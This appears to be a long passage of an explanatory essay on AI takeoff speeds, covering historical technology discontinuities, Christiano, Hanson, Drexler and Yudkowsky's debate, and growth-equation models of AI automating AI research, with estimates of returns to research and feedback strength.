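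Christiano's strongest evidence in 2022 was that AI was learning to program with much the same styles and tools as people. He also thought it was on course to reach human level at software engineering at about the same time as at other work. He expected research to come fairly late, but that seems less likely now. Coding is a large part of AI research, and the eightfold rise in code merged at Anthropic suggests that AI became useful for that part early.

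### Hanson's economy and Drexler's services

Robin Hanson's version of the gradual view depends more on how innovation spreads through an economy. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that he expected the AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways, and each invention gave other people something to build on. Industrialisation changed the world over decades, not at a single moment. If AI develops in the same way, one project's discoveries are a small part of the total and cannot put it far ahead of everyone else.

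Hanson accepts that AI will improve AI. Christiano recalls him speculating that, within a few years of the first computer emulations of human brains, other AI systems might be able to double their own productivity within weeks. He and Yudkowsky disagree about whether this would happen first, and inside one project.

Christiano disagrees with many of Hanson's more detailed claims, such as the claim that AI will be messy and have many parts, and thinks the gradual view does not depend on them. This makes the view easier to defend, because some of Hanson's expectations now look wrong. Hanson thought human-level AI would begin with brain emulations, but machine learning has advanced much faster than brain emulation. Yudkowsky also sees the breadth of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as evidence against Hanson's expectation of separate systems for separate domains.

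Drexler (2019) gives the version closest to today's research assistants in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler treats AI as a collection of services, such as translation and image recognition. Developing new services is itself a service, with tasks such as interpreting a request, suggesting a design, building and testing the system, and upgrading it. As AI takes over more of these tasks, the technology improves faster, and the improved technology can take over still more of them. This feedback runs through many tools and the people who use them, so no program has to rewrite itself or be generally intelligent.

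Drexler argues that an agent that transforms itself would be harder to build than AI that helps developers with their research. Any technique that allowed an agent to improve itself would first allow developers to speed up their ordinary research. He therefore expects highly capable AI services to exist before self-transforming agents do.

In 2019 he thought that fundamental new ideas would depend on people for some time, but that automating fairly narrow kinds of search could greatly speed up testing those ideas and combining them with existing methods. He warned that looking only at full automation would distract people from how partial automation speeds up automation itself. He also thought AI might advance surprisingly rapidly by this route, even though each step is gradual.

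Part of Drexler's account has held up well. Anthropic's staff told METR that their research advances mainly with AI assistance, so the feedback runs through the company's development process, much as he described. But the assistants are general language models, whereas Drexler emphasised systems built for particular tasks.

### How often technology has jumped

Much of the support for the gradual view comes from the history of technology. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last substantially updated in 2020, covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to superconductors. AI Impacts looked for possible jumps using its researchers' own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from others, including some from a public bounty. It then chose measures that had historical data. It called a jump robust if the earlier trend was regular enough for the jump to stand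 out clearly.

The study found 88 jumps across 38 trends, each worth ten years or more of earlier progress. Of these, 39 were worth at least a century. Only ten events caused a jump that was both robust and worth a century, including the Pyramid of Djoser, the first two working transatlantic telegraph cables and the first nuclear weapons. Eighteen of the trends had no jump of even ten years.

These figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain them. About a third of its trends had a robust jump of a century or more. A separate survey, *A prior for technological discontinuities*, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies and assumed that about a third of those, or four in 50 (8%), would meet AI Impacts' stricter standard.

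The rate per year is much lower. Grace reports an average of one robust jump of a century or more of progress per thousand years of a trend, so a large jump is very unlikely in any given year. But such jumps supplied about 14% of a trend's total progress on average. Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, but still not that common.

Neither of the survey's two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had a ten-year jump. The neural network AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend when it won the ImageNet image-labelling contest in 2012. The AlexNet comparison is weak evidence, because the earlier trend covered just two years.

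Some kinds of measure jumped much more often than others:

| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 73 | 32 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per person per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 5 | 4 |

Features are good to have but are not the main purpose of the work. Performance measures are closer to what people are trying to achieve, and they jumped much less. This fits Christiano's claim, made in reply to the chimpanzee argument, that progress is smoother on whatever people are optimising. However, the survey included only six trends in product performance.

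Penicillin is a famous invention that did not break the trend. AI Impacts examined syphilis, one of its main early uses, and found no sudden jump equal to ten years of progress in reducing US cases or deaths. The earlier drug already worked about as well for patients who took it, though it was much more unpleasant.

Nuclear weapons show how the argument can fail. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from around half the power of TNT to twice its power, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were around 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump that AI Impacts counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. Grace notes that by the time people understood that such weapons were possible, they were well worth developing on a huge scale, so nobody could profit from a weaker version first. Even so, AI Impacts found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

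AI Impacts gives a theoretical reason why value for money might rise more smoothly than technical performance. Suppose a gun became a hundred times as useful once its bullets passed 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then jump, but the new gun would cost so much more that buyers would gain little.

AI Impacts also reviewed eleven arguments that AGI would be an exception and found none of them convincing. It concluded that there is no good reason to think a large discontinuity is more likely around AGI than for technologies in general, where the base rate is extremely low, though it called the question open. One argument was that intelligence might depend on one simple algorithm. AI Impacts replied that people have invented many simple things, yet large jumps are rare. It also argued that feedback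 loops are common and very rarely run fast and far enough to dominate the world.

AI Impacts reached this verdict before finishing the survey, when it had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. The finished survey found many more, so the base rate should be somewhat higher than AI Impacts assumed. The reply about feedback loops is also provisional. AI Impacts said the case for an intelligence explosion could become strong if quantitative models of the loop suggested very fast growth.

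### Precursors that have little effect

Yudkowsky disputed the premise that a slightly worse system is almost as useful. He argued in 2021 that an earlier system can have 95% of a later one's technology but less than 10% of its effect. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a leading Go player in 2016, added little to existing AI technology but broke the trend in Go. No cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and 10% of its transactions existed a year before Bitcoin. The prototypes that the Wright brothers built before their first successful aircraft were not aircraft that just flew 80% slower.

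Christiano replied that AlphaGo came when a large laboratory entered a field where individual programmers had set the records. A sudden rise in spending can produce a sudden rise in performance, and he thought even this jump amounted to only a few years of progress. He expected companies to be investing vast sums in AI well before it became extremely powerful. With so many competitors trying to make AI useful, somebody would already have found most of the easy gains.

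The Wright brothers are a weaker example of a sudden jump than they seem. Their first aircraft did achieve flight suddenly, but early aircraft travelled only hundreds of feet, and the record-setting flight across the Atlantic was still sixteen years away. A technology can start working suddenly and still be almost useless at first. AI Impacts makes the related point that when an important invention starts from zero, older methods have usually already made progress on some broader goal it serves, such as turning resources into profit.

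Yudkowsky answered that competitors fill the gaps only if they know where to look. The industry as a whole might spend a trillion dollars while one team tried something slightly different. He gave the example of AlphaGo, since no other team of that size and with those resources was building a similar system. On Christiano's view, nobody should be able to spend $1 billion on the crucial approach before someone else has spent $100 million on it. Yudkowsky thought the history of technology gave little reason to rely on this. Christiano agreed that individual projects often go from failing to working after a single fix, but he did not expect this of the leading systems.

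Yudkowsky allowed that powerful AI might emerge from a gold rush, with dozens of competitors adding small improvements. The development of large language models has looked more like that than like a small team working alone, as the Wright brothers did. AI research assistants could make progress either smoother or more sudden. They let more teams explore neglected ideas, which would fill gaps sooner, but they also let a small team get further with an idea before anyone else notices it.

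Yudkowsky also expects precursors to have little effect because of regulation. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day makes little difference if approval takes years. Perfect machine translation would not remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. Yudkowsky has said in earnest that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. He expected world output to stay close to its trend until a sudden end. Christiano thought it unlikely that every country would hold AI back, and pointed to factories, solar panels, robots and data centres as areas where AI could raise output.

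This objection weakens Christiano's economic test more than his view of AI research. A model that helps engineers inside an AI company does not need the approvals that a new vaccine does. Weaker systems could therefore speed up research for years while regulation limited their effect on the rest of the economy.

### The world-output test in 2026

By December 2026, neither of the doublings in Christiano's test had happened. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* gave the doubling time of world output as about 25 years, or growth of just under 3% a year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy is growing.

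The sooner very powerful AI arrives, the less time weaker systems have to spread and double the economy first, so a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense becomes less likely. Some observers who expect superintelligence soon therefore predict a fast takeoff by his definition. They can also point out that AI's abilities have grown faster than the economic value it produces.

World output is also a poor measure of some kinds of progress. Suppose the economy spends half its resources on each of two goods, and people always want them in equal amounts. If AI makes one of them ten times cheaper to produce, the economy can make about 1.8 times as much of both. If AI makes it ten thousand times cheaper, the economy can still make only about twice as much. The good that AI cannot make cheaper limits output, so an enormous advance in AI might barely raise the total.

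A fast takeoff by this test would refute Christiano's forecast about the economy, but it would not show that AI research had jumped. The pace of AI progress is more direct evidence on that question. The change in pace that METR found at Anthropic came while people still controlled the research, which fits the gradual view. But Christiano also expected AI to be transforming much other work by about that stage, and this is not yet visible in world output.

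## The view that a smooth feedback loop can still be very fast

People who expect an accelerating loop can accept most of Christiano's argument. They can agree that weaker AI comes first, that each new system improves on the last by an ordinary amount, and that nobody suddenly discovers a missing insight. They add that the steps may come at shorter and shorter intervals, until a few weeks bring as much progress as a year did before.

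Tom Davidson has done much of the work of modeling this idea, first at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and then at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI took over all the work of improving AI software while the stock of hardware stayed fixed. Software here means everything except the hardware, including network designs, training methods, data and the programs that turn a model into an agent. If progress kept speeding up under those conditions, they would call it a software intelligence explosion. They stress that their analysis "does NOT depend on any discontinuous jumps".

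### An example with papers

Eth and Davidson start with a single AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software has become efficient enough for the same hardware to run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers, and the one after that 18. Two researchers need three months to write six papers, and four researchers need four and a half months to write 18. The workforce doubles each time but the work triples, so progress slows.

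Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. The first three doublings take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and if the pattern continued forever, all the doublings combined would take eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress speeds up if each doubling takes less than twice as much work as the one before, and slows down if it takes more.

### The growth equation

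A standard economic model of research expresses this as an equation:

growth rate of A = c × L^λ × A^(−β)

A is the level of software, L is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. When λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. When it is lower, the speedup is smaller because researchers partly duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how fast ideas get harder to find as software improves.

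If research effort grows at a steady rate, the growth rate of A settles where the gain from extra effort offsets the growing difficulty. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) notes that A then grows λ/β times as fast as L. This ratio is the returns to research, r, the number of times software doubles each time total research effort doubles. Researchers can therefore estimate r from a period in which people did all the work.

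Once AI does all the research, L rises with A. Software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. Putting A in place of L gives

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)

Growth now speeds up as software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long. The table compares two cases in which the first doubling takes 12 months.

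| | λ = 0.75, β = 0.5 (r = 1.5) | λ = 0.5, β = 1 (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.84 | 1.41 |
| 2nd doubling | 10 months | 17 months |
| 3rd doubling | 8.5 months | 24 months |
| 5th doubling | 6 months | 48 months |
| 10th doubling | 2.5 months | 272 months |
| First ten doublings together | 62 months | 75 years |

In the first case, the equation fits an unlimited number of doublings into about 75 months. No real process can do this, so the equation must fail at some point. But the first ten doublings already multiply the software level by about a thousand. They take a little over five years in the first case and a lifetime in the second, without a jump in either curve.

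r determines whether progress speeds up, but not how quickly. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.2, r is again 1.5, yet each doubling takes 0.93 times as long as the last and the whole series takes 15 years instead of six. Nor does an r below 1 stop progress in the way that a feedback gain below 1 makes a series of improvements die out. Software goes on doubling, at longer and longer intervals.

Steady exponential growth would require an r of exactly 1. Yudkowsky similarly argued that a self-improving AI would either stall or take off. Eth and Davidson suggest that people might still keep progress close to a steady exponential by putting up barriers when it felt too fast and removing them when it felt too slow. They compare this to the COVID pandemic, when many countries tightened restrictions as infections rose and relaxed them as infections fell.

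### Estimates of r

Eth and Davidson's main evidence comes from image recognition between 2012 and 2022, when the compute needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. The research group Epoch AI compared this with growth in the number of authors publishing in the field and reached a central estimate for r of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for less closely related fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning needs, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

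Eth and Davidson also made a much rougher estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. That implies an r of about 4.

Eth and Davidson then adjusted for gains that these figures leave out. Fine-tuning and better tools multiply the gains from better training, which might double r. New abilities that do not show up as efficiency might double it again. Their best guess for r was then about 1 to 4. They lowered this to about 0.5 to 2 for the case where hardware is fixed, because researchers made the historical gains while their compute was growing quickly and could pick the easiest improvements at each new scale.

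This range includes values above and below 1, and the adjustments used to produce it are guesses roughly as large as the effect they are meant to help detect. Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming fixed hardware and no human effort to prevent it. That is a fair reading of their evidence, which makes acceleration plausible but not clearly the most likely outcome.

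Newer estimates are somewhat higher. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found central values between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The 90% range was entirely above 1 in only one area. Chan's co-authors include Eth, Davidson, and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, so the article is not an independent check on the Forethought model.

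Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling would take about 76% as long as the last. Chan and colleagues start from a doubling time of 4.5 months, their figure for current gains in training efficiency. AI progress would then become ten times as fast within about 17 months of full automation, so a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

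A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means doubling the number of researchers would multiply the pace of research by about 2.6, although Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate one another's work. With the same r, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 44 months if it were 0.5. Progress would still accelerate, but people would have two or three times as long to respond.

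Chan and colleagues give several other reasons for doubt. The estimates measure how much compute it takes to train a system, while the size of an AI workforce depends on how much it takes to run one. The estimates also come from years when compute was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from larger machines, which would make r too high for a period of fixed hardware. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements that developers make after the main training. One brilliant researcher may also be worth more than any number of mediocre ones, so better AI might add more to research than the count of AI workers suggests.

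Progress could be fast for a while even if r is below 1. In an example from Eth and Davidson, r is 0.7 and software doubles in one month when AI first automates all the research. Each doubling takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times as good in a little under a year. They think this is roughly comparable to the yearly gain in leading AI systems in 2025 from software, hardware and spending combined. If r were 3, the doublings after the first month would take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days. Both examples ignore duplicated effort, and accounting for it would bring the two paths closer together.

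### How far it could run before reaching limits

r cannot stay above 1 for ever. A fixed stock of hardware can run only so good a program, and near that limit no amount of research would produce another doubling. The size of an explosion therefore depends on how far the first fully automated research system is from the limit.

Eth and Davidson see no good reason for the limit to lie just above human level. They describe humans as the first species on Earth clever enough for science, and probably far from the most intelligent one possible. They also compare AI training with human learning. By rough estimates, a brain performs about 10^24 operations between birth and productive adulthood, whereas the largest AI training runs were already close to 10^26 in early 2025. An AI that learned as efficiently as a person would need about a hundredth of that compute, a gain of between six and seven doublings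 in efficiency. Eth and Davidson expect that the first system able to automate all AI research will use far more training compute, which would leave room for more doublings.

The comparison suggests that there is room for improvement, but not that researchers can make those improvements quickly. Forethought's estimate of the limits relied on interviews. In a reply to a reader of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, its author said he asked people how efficiency might improve beyond the level of the brain and by how much, then had others review the answers. He called the results "especially speculative" and agreed that it was fair to want a much wider range, which would put more probability on very dramatic explosions.

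### The time each round takes

AI has to finish an improvement before it can benefit from it, but the equation treats progress as continuous, as if each small improvement went straight back into research. Forethought's *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?* gives the resulting delays as a reason not to expect an extremely sudden change. The delays are shortest for software and probably longest for chip production, so the move from human-driven to AI-driven progress could be most sudden in software.

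Even software has slow steps, such as the main training run of a leading model, which takes months. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use some of their efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If the first run took two months and each later run took 90% as long as the last, any number of runs would fit into 20 months. If each took 75% as long, they would fit into eight. Davidson estimated that the need to retrain models would make the path from full automation to superhuman AI one to three times as long.

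The philosopher Toby Ord examined this assumption in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) and found that growth can head towards infinity at a fixed date only if the time for one trip round the loop quickly approaches zero. He also pointed out that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, each round might take a month and bring a larger percentage gain than the last. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* contains another formula, in which the growth rate depends on the logarithm of research effort. It produces the same kind of growth if AI supplies that effort.

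Ord's result rules out the most extreme forecasts but not the main claim of the accelerating-loop view. For that claim to hold, the pace must rise perhaps tenfold, which may be possible with rounds of a few weeks.

### Why AI below human level gives the loop a weak start

All these calculations assume that AI does all of AI research. AI below human level does only part of it, so an improvement in software adds much less to total research effort, as in Bostrom's account of the time before crossover.

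Suppose that AI's work can substitute for people's and that the human contribution stays constant. The growth equation then implies that progress speeds up only when λ × s > β, or equivalently s > 1/r, where s is AI's share of research effort. AI would have to supply more than two-thirds of the effort if r is 1.5, and more than five-sixths if r is 1.2.

AI companies have been adding researchers, though, so acceleration can start earlier. Suppose λ is 0.75, r is 1.5, and human research effort doubles every 18 months, so software doubles every 12 months. When AI supplies 10% of the effort, its contribution grows faster than the human part and the pace of progress begins to rise, but by less than 2% a year. At the same starting pace, the rise would be about 9% a year if AI supplied half the effort and about 17% if it supplied all of it. The feedback is there from the start, but for a long time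 it is too weak to notice among the other things that affect progress.

The main difference from the critical-threshold view is that nothing abrupt happens at the threshold. Above a share of 1/r, the loop could keep accelerating without any growth in human effort. But crossing that point only changes the growth rate from falling slightly to rising slightly, and an AI system just below it is nearly as useful as one just above it.

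Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. This share is not quite the same as s, since a quarter of the work may contribute more or less than a quarter of the progress. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains from AI are not yet large enough for an intelligence explosion, but are probably approaching that level. The speed of the rise is more striking than the current share, because the loop would not stay weak for long if the share kept growing this quickly.

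Once AI can do nearly all the work, much of the extra speed comes from the size of the AI workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens (fragments of text) per day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. At that rate, the compute could supply the equivalent of about 20 million researchers (plausibly 2 million to 200 million), compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. The estimate assumes AI systems that match experts and cost about as much to run as current ones.

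Eth and Davidson guess that a workforce of millions of AI researchers might cut the time AI software takes to double in efficiency from about six months to one or two. This speedup would happen even if r were below 1, because it depends on the number of AI researchers, not on whether progress keeps accelerating afterwards. It might look like a jump if the whole workforce became available at once.

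Eth and Davidson give two reasons why there probably would not be a sudden jump. AI will already be doing most research tasks before it can do all of them, so part of the gain will come before full automation. The first systems that can do everything may also be very expensive to run. If they had to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, 10 million of them would be worth only a few thousand experts. The workforce would then grow as the cost of running them fell.

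Extra copies are also of limited use while some tasks remain beyond AI. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds this limit to the condition for an explosion. In its model, two things limit how strongly better AI raises research capacity: the growth of effective compute (compute multiplied by the quality of the software that runs on it) and how quickly the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. The weaker of the two effects determines whether progress accelerates. Developers could therefore make AI far cheaper to run and still see little acceleration if it learned new research skills slowly. This is a serious problem for any argument that AI below human level could cause an explosion through extra copies alone.

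### Davidson's 2023 framework

Davidson had already modelled the years of partial automation in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, which he introduced in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*. In this framework, an AI system's ability depends on the effective compute used to train it. More capable AI can automate more tasks, which speeds up progress by attracting more investment, helping engineers make cheaper hardware, and helping researchers find better algorithms.

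Davidson's slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, measure takeoff as the time between AI that can do 20% of the tasks in the economy and AI that can do all of them. He weighted the tasks by their economic value in 2022. The length of takeoff follows from a simple division:

years of takeoff = difficulty gap ÷ speed of crossing it

The difficulty gap is how much more effective compute it takes to train the second AI than the first. Davidson counted it in factors of ten.

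| | Difficulty gap | Speed per year | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 factor of ten | 2 factors of ten | 0.5 years |
| Median | 3.5 | 1.3 | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 | 0.5 | 16 years |

The gap is the more uncertain of the two inputs. Davidson thought it might be small because brain size seems to have a large effect on intelligence, and because it is hard in practice to automate just 20% of a job. It might be large because the economy's tasks vary hugely, and some suit AI much better than others. These broad considerations support any gap from tenfold to a hundred-million-fold.

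The evidence for the speed was firmer. During the previous decade, the effective compute in the largest training runs had grown about tenfold a year. By Davidson's measure, higher spending accounted for half of that growth, better algorithms for 40%, and cheaper compute for the remaining 10%. He expected spending to grow more slowly during takeoff, but he expected AI help to double the rate of progress in both algorithms and hardware. Without that help, his figures would give a takeoff of a little over four years instead of three. In the median case, partial automation shortens takeoff noticeably, but most of the speed comes from heavy spending and ordinary research.

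In Davidson's median forecast, software progress accelerates smoothly, but most of the acceleration comes in the last two years before full automation. Ten years before full automation, software takes 2.9 years to double. The doubling time falls to 2.4 years at five years before, 1.2 years at two years before, and 0.2 years at one year before. Davidson thought superintelligence would more likely than not follow within 12 months of full automation.

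Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* lets readers change the inputs and see how the forecast responds. The acceleration is particularly sensitive to two of them, and largely disappears if extra researchers working in parallel add very little or if the tasks that AI cannot do hold up all the others.

Davidson's framework assumes that AI's abilities improve continuously, so it cannot settle whether progress will be gradual or sudden. He listed this assumption among the framework's limitations, and noted that it also leaves out any delay between developing AI and using it, and does not treat data as a possible constraint. The framework shows that a takeoff of a few years does not require a jump, but somebody who expects a new kind of AI to replace deep learning has no reason to accept the assumption of continuous improvement.

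Davidson's forecast of investment now looks too cautious. He guessed that investors would recognise AI's importance around 2034, but according to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are already spending more as a share of the American economy than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. This spending is one reason takeoff might arrive earlier than he expected, even if AI helps only modestly with research.

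### Feedback loops that never ran away

AI Impacts objects that feedback loops very rarely run away, and computer chips are a good example. Better chips run better design software, which helps engineers design better chips. This loop has operated for decades without an explosion.

Chan and colleagues reply that AI may contribute more to its own next generation than chips do to theirs. Better chips help engineers with their work, but AI can also take over that work. As AI does more of the research, each improvement speeds up more of the process.

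The estimates of r for hardware support this reply. Davidson put r at about 7 for computing hardware in general and about 5 for the graphics processors used in AI between 2006 and 2022, though he and Eth say that both figures may be too high. Both are far above any recent estimate for AI software. The growth equation implies that if chips had done the research on chips, the loop would have run away long ago. Instead, chip research relied mainly on people and money. Engineers need computers to design modern chips, but doubling the speed of those computers does not have the same effect as doubling the number of engineers.

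The case for an accelerating loop therefore depends heavily on AI replacing research effort. An assistant that every researcher uses all day might still be more like design software than a colleague. Then even an r well above 1 would not make the loop run away. A system that carries out whole projects is closer to a colleague, so for this view the move from assistance to supervised projects matters more than any particular test score.

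AI Impacts thought that quantitative models could strengthen the case for an explosion. Such models now exist, and some suggest very fast growth, but they have the same weakness as the historical comparison. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have checked the models' equations against growth of a few percent a year, while an intelligence explosion could involve growth of tens of percent or more. The models show that the historical record does not rule out an explosion, but they are much weaker evidence that one will happen, especially while people still do a large share of the research.

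## The view that the loop dies down

People who expect the loop to die down think that AI gets more useful with each round, but that the difficulty of finding further improvements grows faster. They therefore expect the pace of progress to still depend on the people, chips and money that companies add.

*Lossy self-improvement* argues that the loop dies down because of a "complexity brake", a term from the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. It quotes Allen's argument that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder, and the finding that patents per thousand people peaked between 1850 and 1900. Patent counts are a poor guide to AI research, so the view needs better evidence.

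In *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?* (September 2026), the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam predicts that AI will improve far faster than nearly any other technology, and that it will eventually work on its own improvement without people. But he estimates that the feedback loop would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, and he doubts that it will run away without a major conceptual breakthrough.

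### Naam's evidence

Naam relies mainly on figures that OpenAI published about its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the task length at which they succeeded 80% of the time was about 15 minutes. Extrapolating from METR's coding tests, Naam would have expected that length to be about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's models that year. He acknowledges that the two sets of tasks differ, but thinks the gap is too large for that to fully explain it.

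In a November follow-up, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he put the figure at 16 minutes for OpenAI and about nine for Google. But an 80% standard hides progress on longer tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success on tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. An agent that fails half the time can still save a researcher a lot of work if its failures are easy to spot.

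Naam's second piece of evidence is that little of the extra AI activity turns into research. OpenAI's researchers used 124 times as many tokens per person as before, and its engineers shipped about seven times as much code. Yet researchers ran only 1.6 times as many experiments each as in 2025. If the extra tokens caused the whole increase, experiments grew roughly as the tenth root of token use, and doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens.

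Naam points out that this was not a controlled experiment. Researchers may spend cheap tokens on work of little value, and may run better experiments rather than more of them. OpenAI doesn't expect progress to keep up with its usage figures. ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens* quotes the company saying AI research has "many potential bottlenecks".

His third argument is that steady progress takes ever more resources. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas reached a similar conclusion. Smith summarises their work in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, writing that AI progress has accelerated but each unit of it has taken more resources than the last. Naam adds that their analysis doesn't show how much of the acceleration came from AI.

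Naam also argued in September that there was no sign yet of faster progress. METR's November finding about Anthropic has made that argument out of date, though Naam replies that much of Anthropic's publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with its rivals.

### More agents, smaller gains

Forecasts of an explosion often rely on millions of AI researchers working in parallel. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that adding agents helps more with solving many problems quickly than with solving harder ones. He thinks the clearest evidence from larger teams of agents shows logarithmic returns or worse, so each doubling of the team improves results by at most the same amount.

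In Eth and Davidson's example, each doubling of software efficiency takes 1.5 times as many papers as the last, but progress accelerates because the AI workforce's output doubles each time. If returns were logarithmic, each doubling of the workforce would instead add one unit of output, raising it from one unit to two, three, four and so on. Progress would then speed up at first but later slow down permanently. If the first doubling of efficiency took 10 months, the next five would take 7.5, 7.5, 8.4, 10.1 and 12.7 months.

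These results come from current agents, and dividing up the work better could improve the results. About 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours. Naam replies that one can't tell from the size of the team how much the additional agents contributed.

### How strong the loop is

Naam calls his figure of 5 to 10 a "tentative calibration". He argues that diminishing returns at every step weaken the loop, so its strength depends on several uncertain quantities multiplied together. In the same month, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) published a separate calculation of this kind in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. They also concluded that the loop does not yet sustain itself, but found a much smaller shortfall.

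Their calculation has three inputs.

- **Returns to research (r): about 1.** The efficiency of AI software roughly triples each year, and so does research effort.
- **The effect of efficiency on ability: about 4.5 points per doubling.** The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. This equals 6.5 points for each unit of efficiency on a natural logarithmic scale.
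- **The effect of ability on research effort: about 9% per point.** This is a rough estimate for the period since coding agents appeared, based on how much AI reportedly helps engineers.

When software becomes twice as efficient, AI therefore gains 4.5 points, which raises research effort by about half. With an r of 1, research effort would have to double for the next doubling of efficiency to come as quickly. In terms of the feedback gain,

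k = 1 × 6.5 × 0.09 ≈ 0.6

For k to reach 1, each point would have to add about 15% to research effort, or 1.7 times the current estimate. Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that AI's contribution per point has been rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining loop soon.

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly efficiency gains from 2.5-fold, for the main training of leading models, to tenfold, for all stages of development. The next table shows k for three of these rates, with research effort still tripling each year.

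| AI's contribution per point | Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | Threefold | Tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 9% | 0.49 | 0.59 | 1.23 |
| 15% | 0.81 | 0.98 | 2.04 |

k rises in proportion to the estimate of AI's contribution. The tenfold estimate of efficiency gains would take k above 1 even with AI's contribution at the current 9%. A faster rise in research effort would lower k, because the same progress would then have taken more work. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months, which suggests research effort may now be more than tripling each year.

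The row for 3% shows how the shortfall could be as large as Naam believes. If compute matters too, making engineers 9% more productive raises total research effort by less than 9%. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour also accounts for a third of research effort, the 9% productivity gain raises total effort by 3%, and k falls to 0.2. The loop would then have to be five times stronger, which is the lower end of Naam's range.

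A k below 1 can still speed up progress substantially. If companies keep adding researchers and chips at the same rate, a constant k of 0.6 eventually makes progress about 2.4 times as fast as it would be without the feedback. A k of 0.1 to 0.2 makes it only 1.1 to 1.25 times as fast. METR's finding that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast, mostly because of AI, fits a k of 0.6 better. It doesn't rule out a k of 0.1 to 0.2, because a single large improvement in AI's usefulness could double the pace for a while even if k is small.

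### Why more researchers need more chips

Researchers test ideas by training models with them, which takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and that the rest went into experiments and other training that did not directly produce a public model. If AI supplies a thousand good ideas a week and the chips can test only fifty, most will go untested that week.

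AI systems that do research also run on chips, so they may compete for compute with the experiments they propose. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports OpenAI's warning that the availability of compute may increasingly determine how fast experiments can run.

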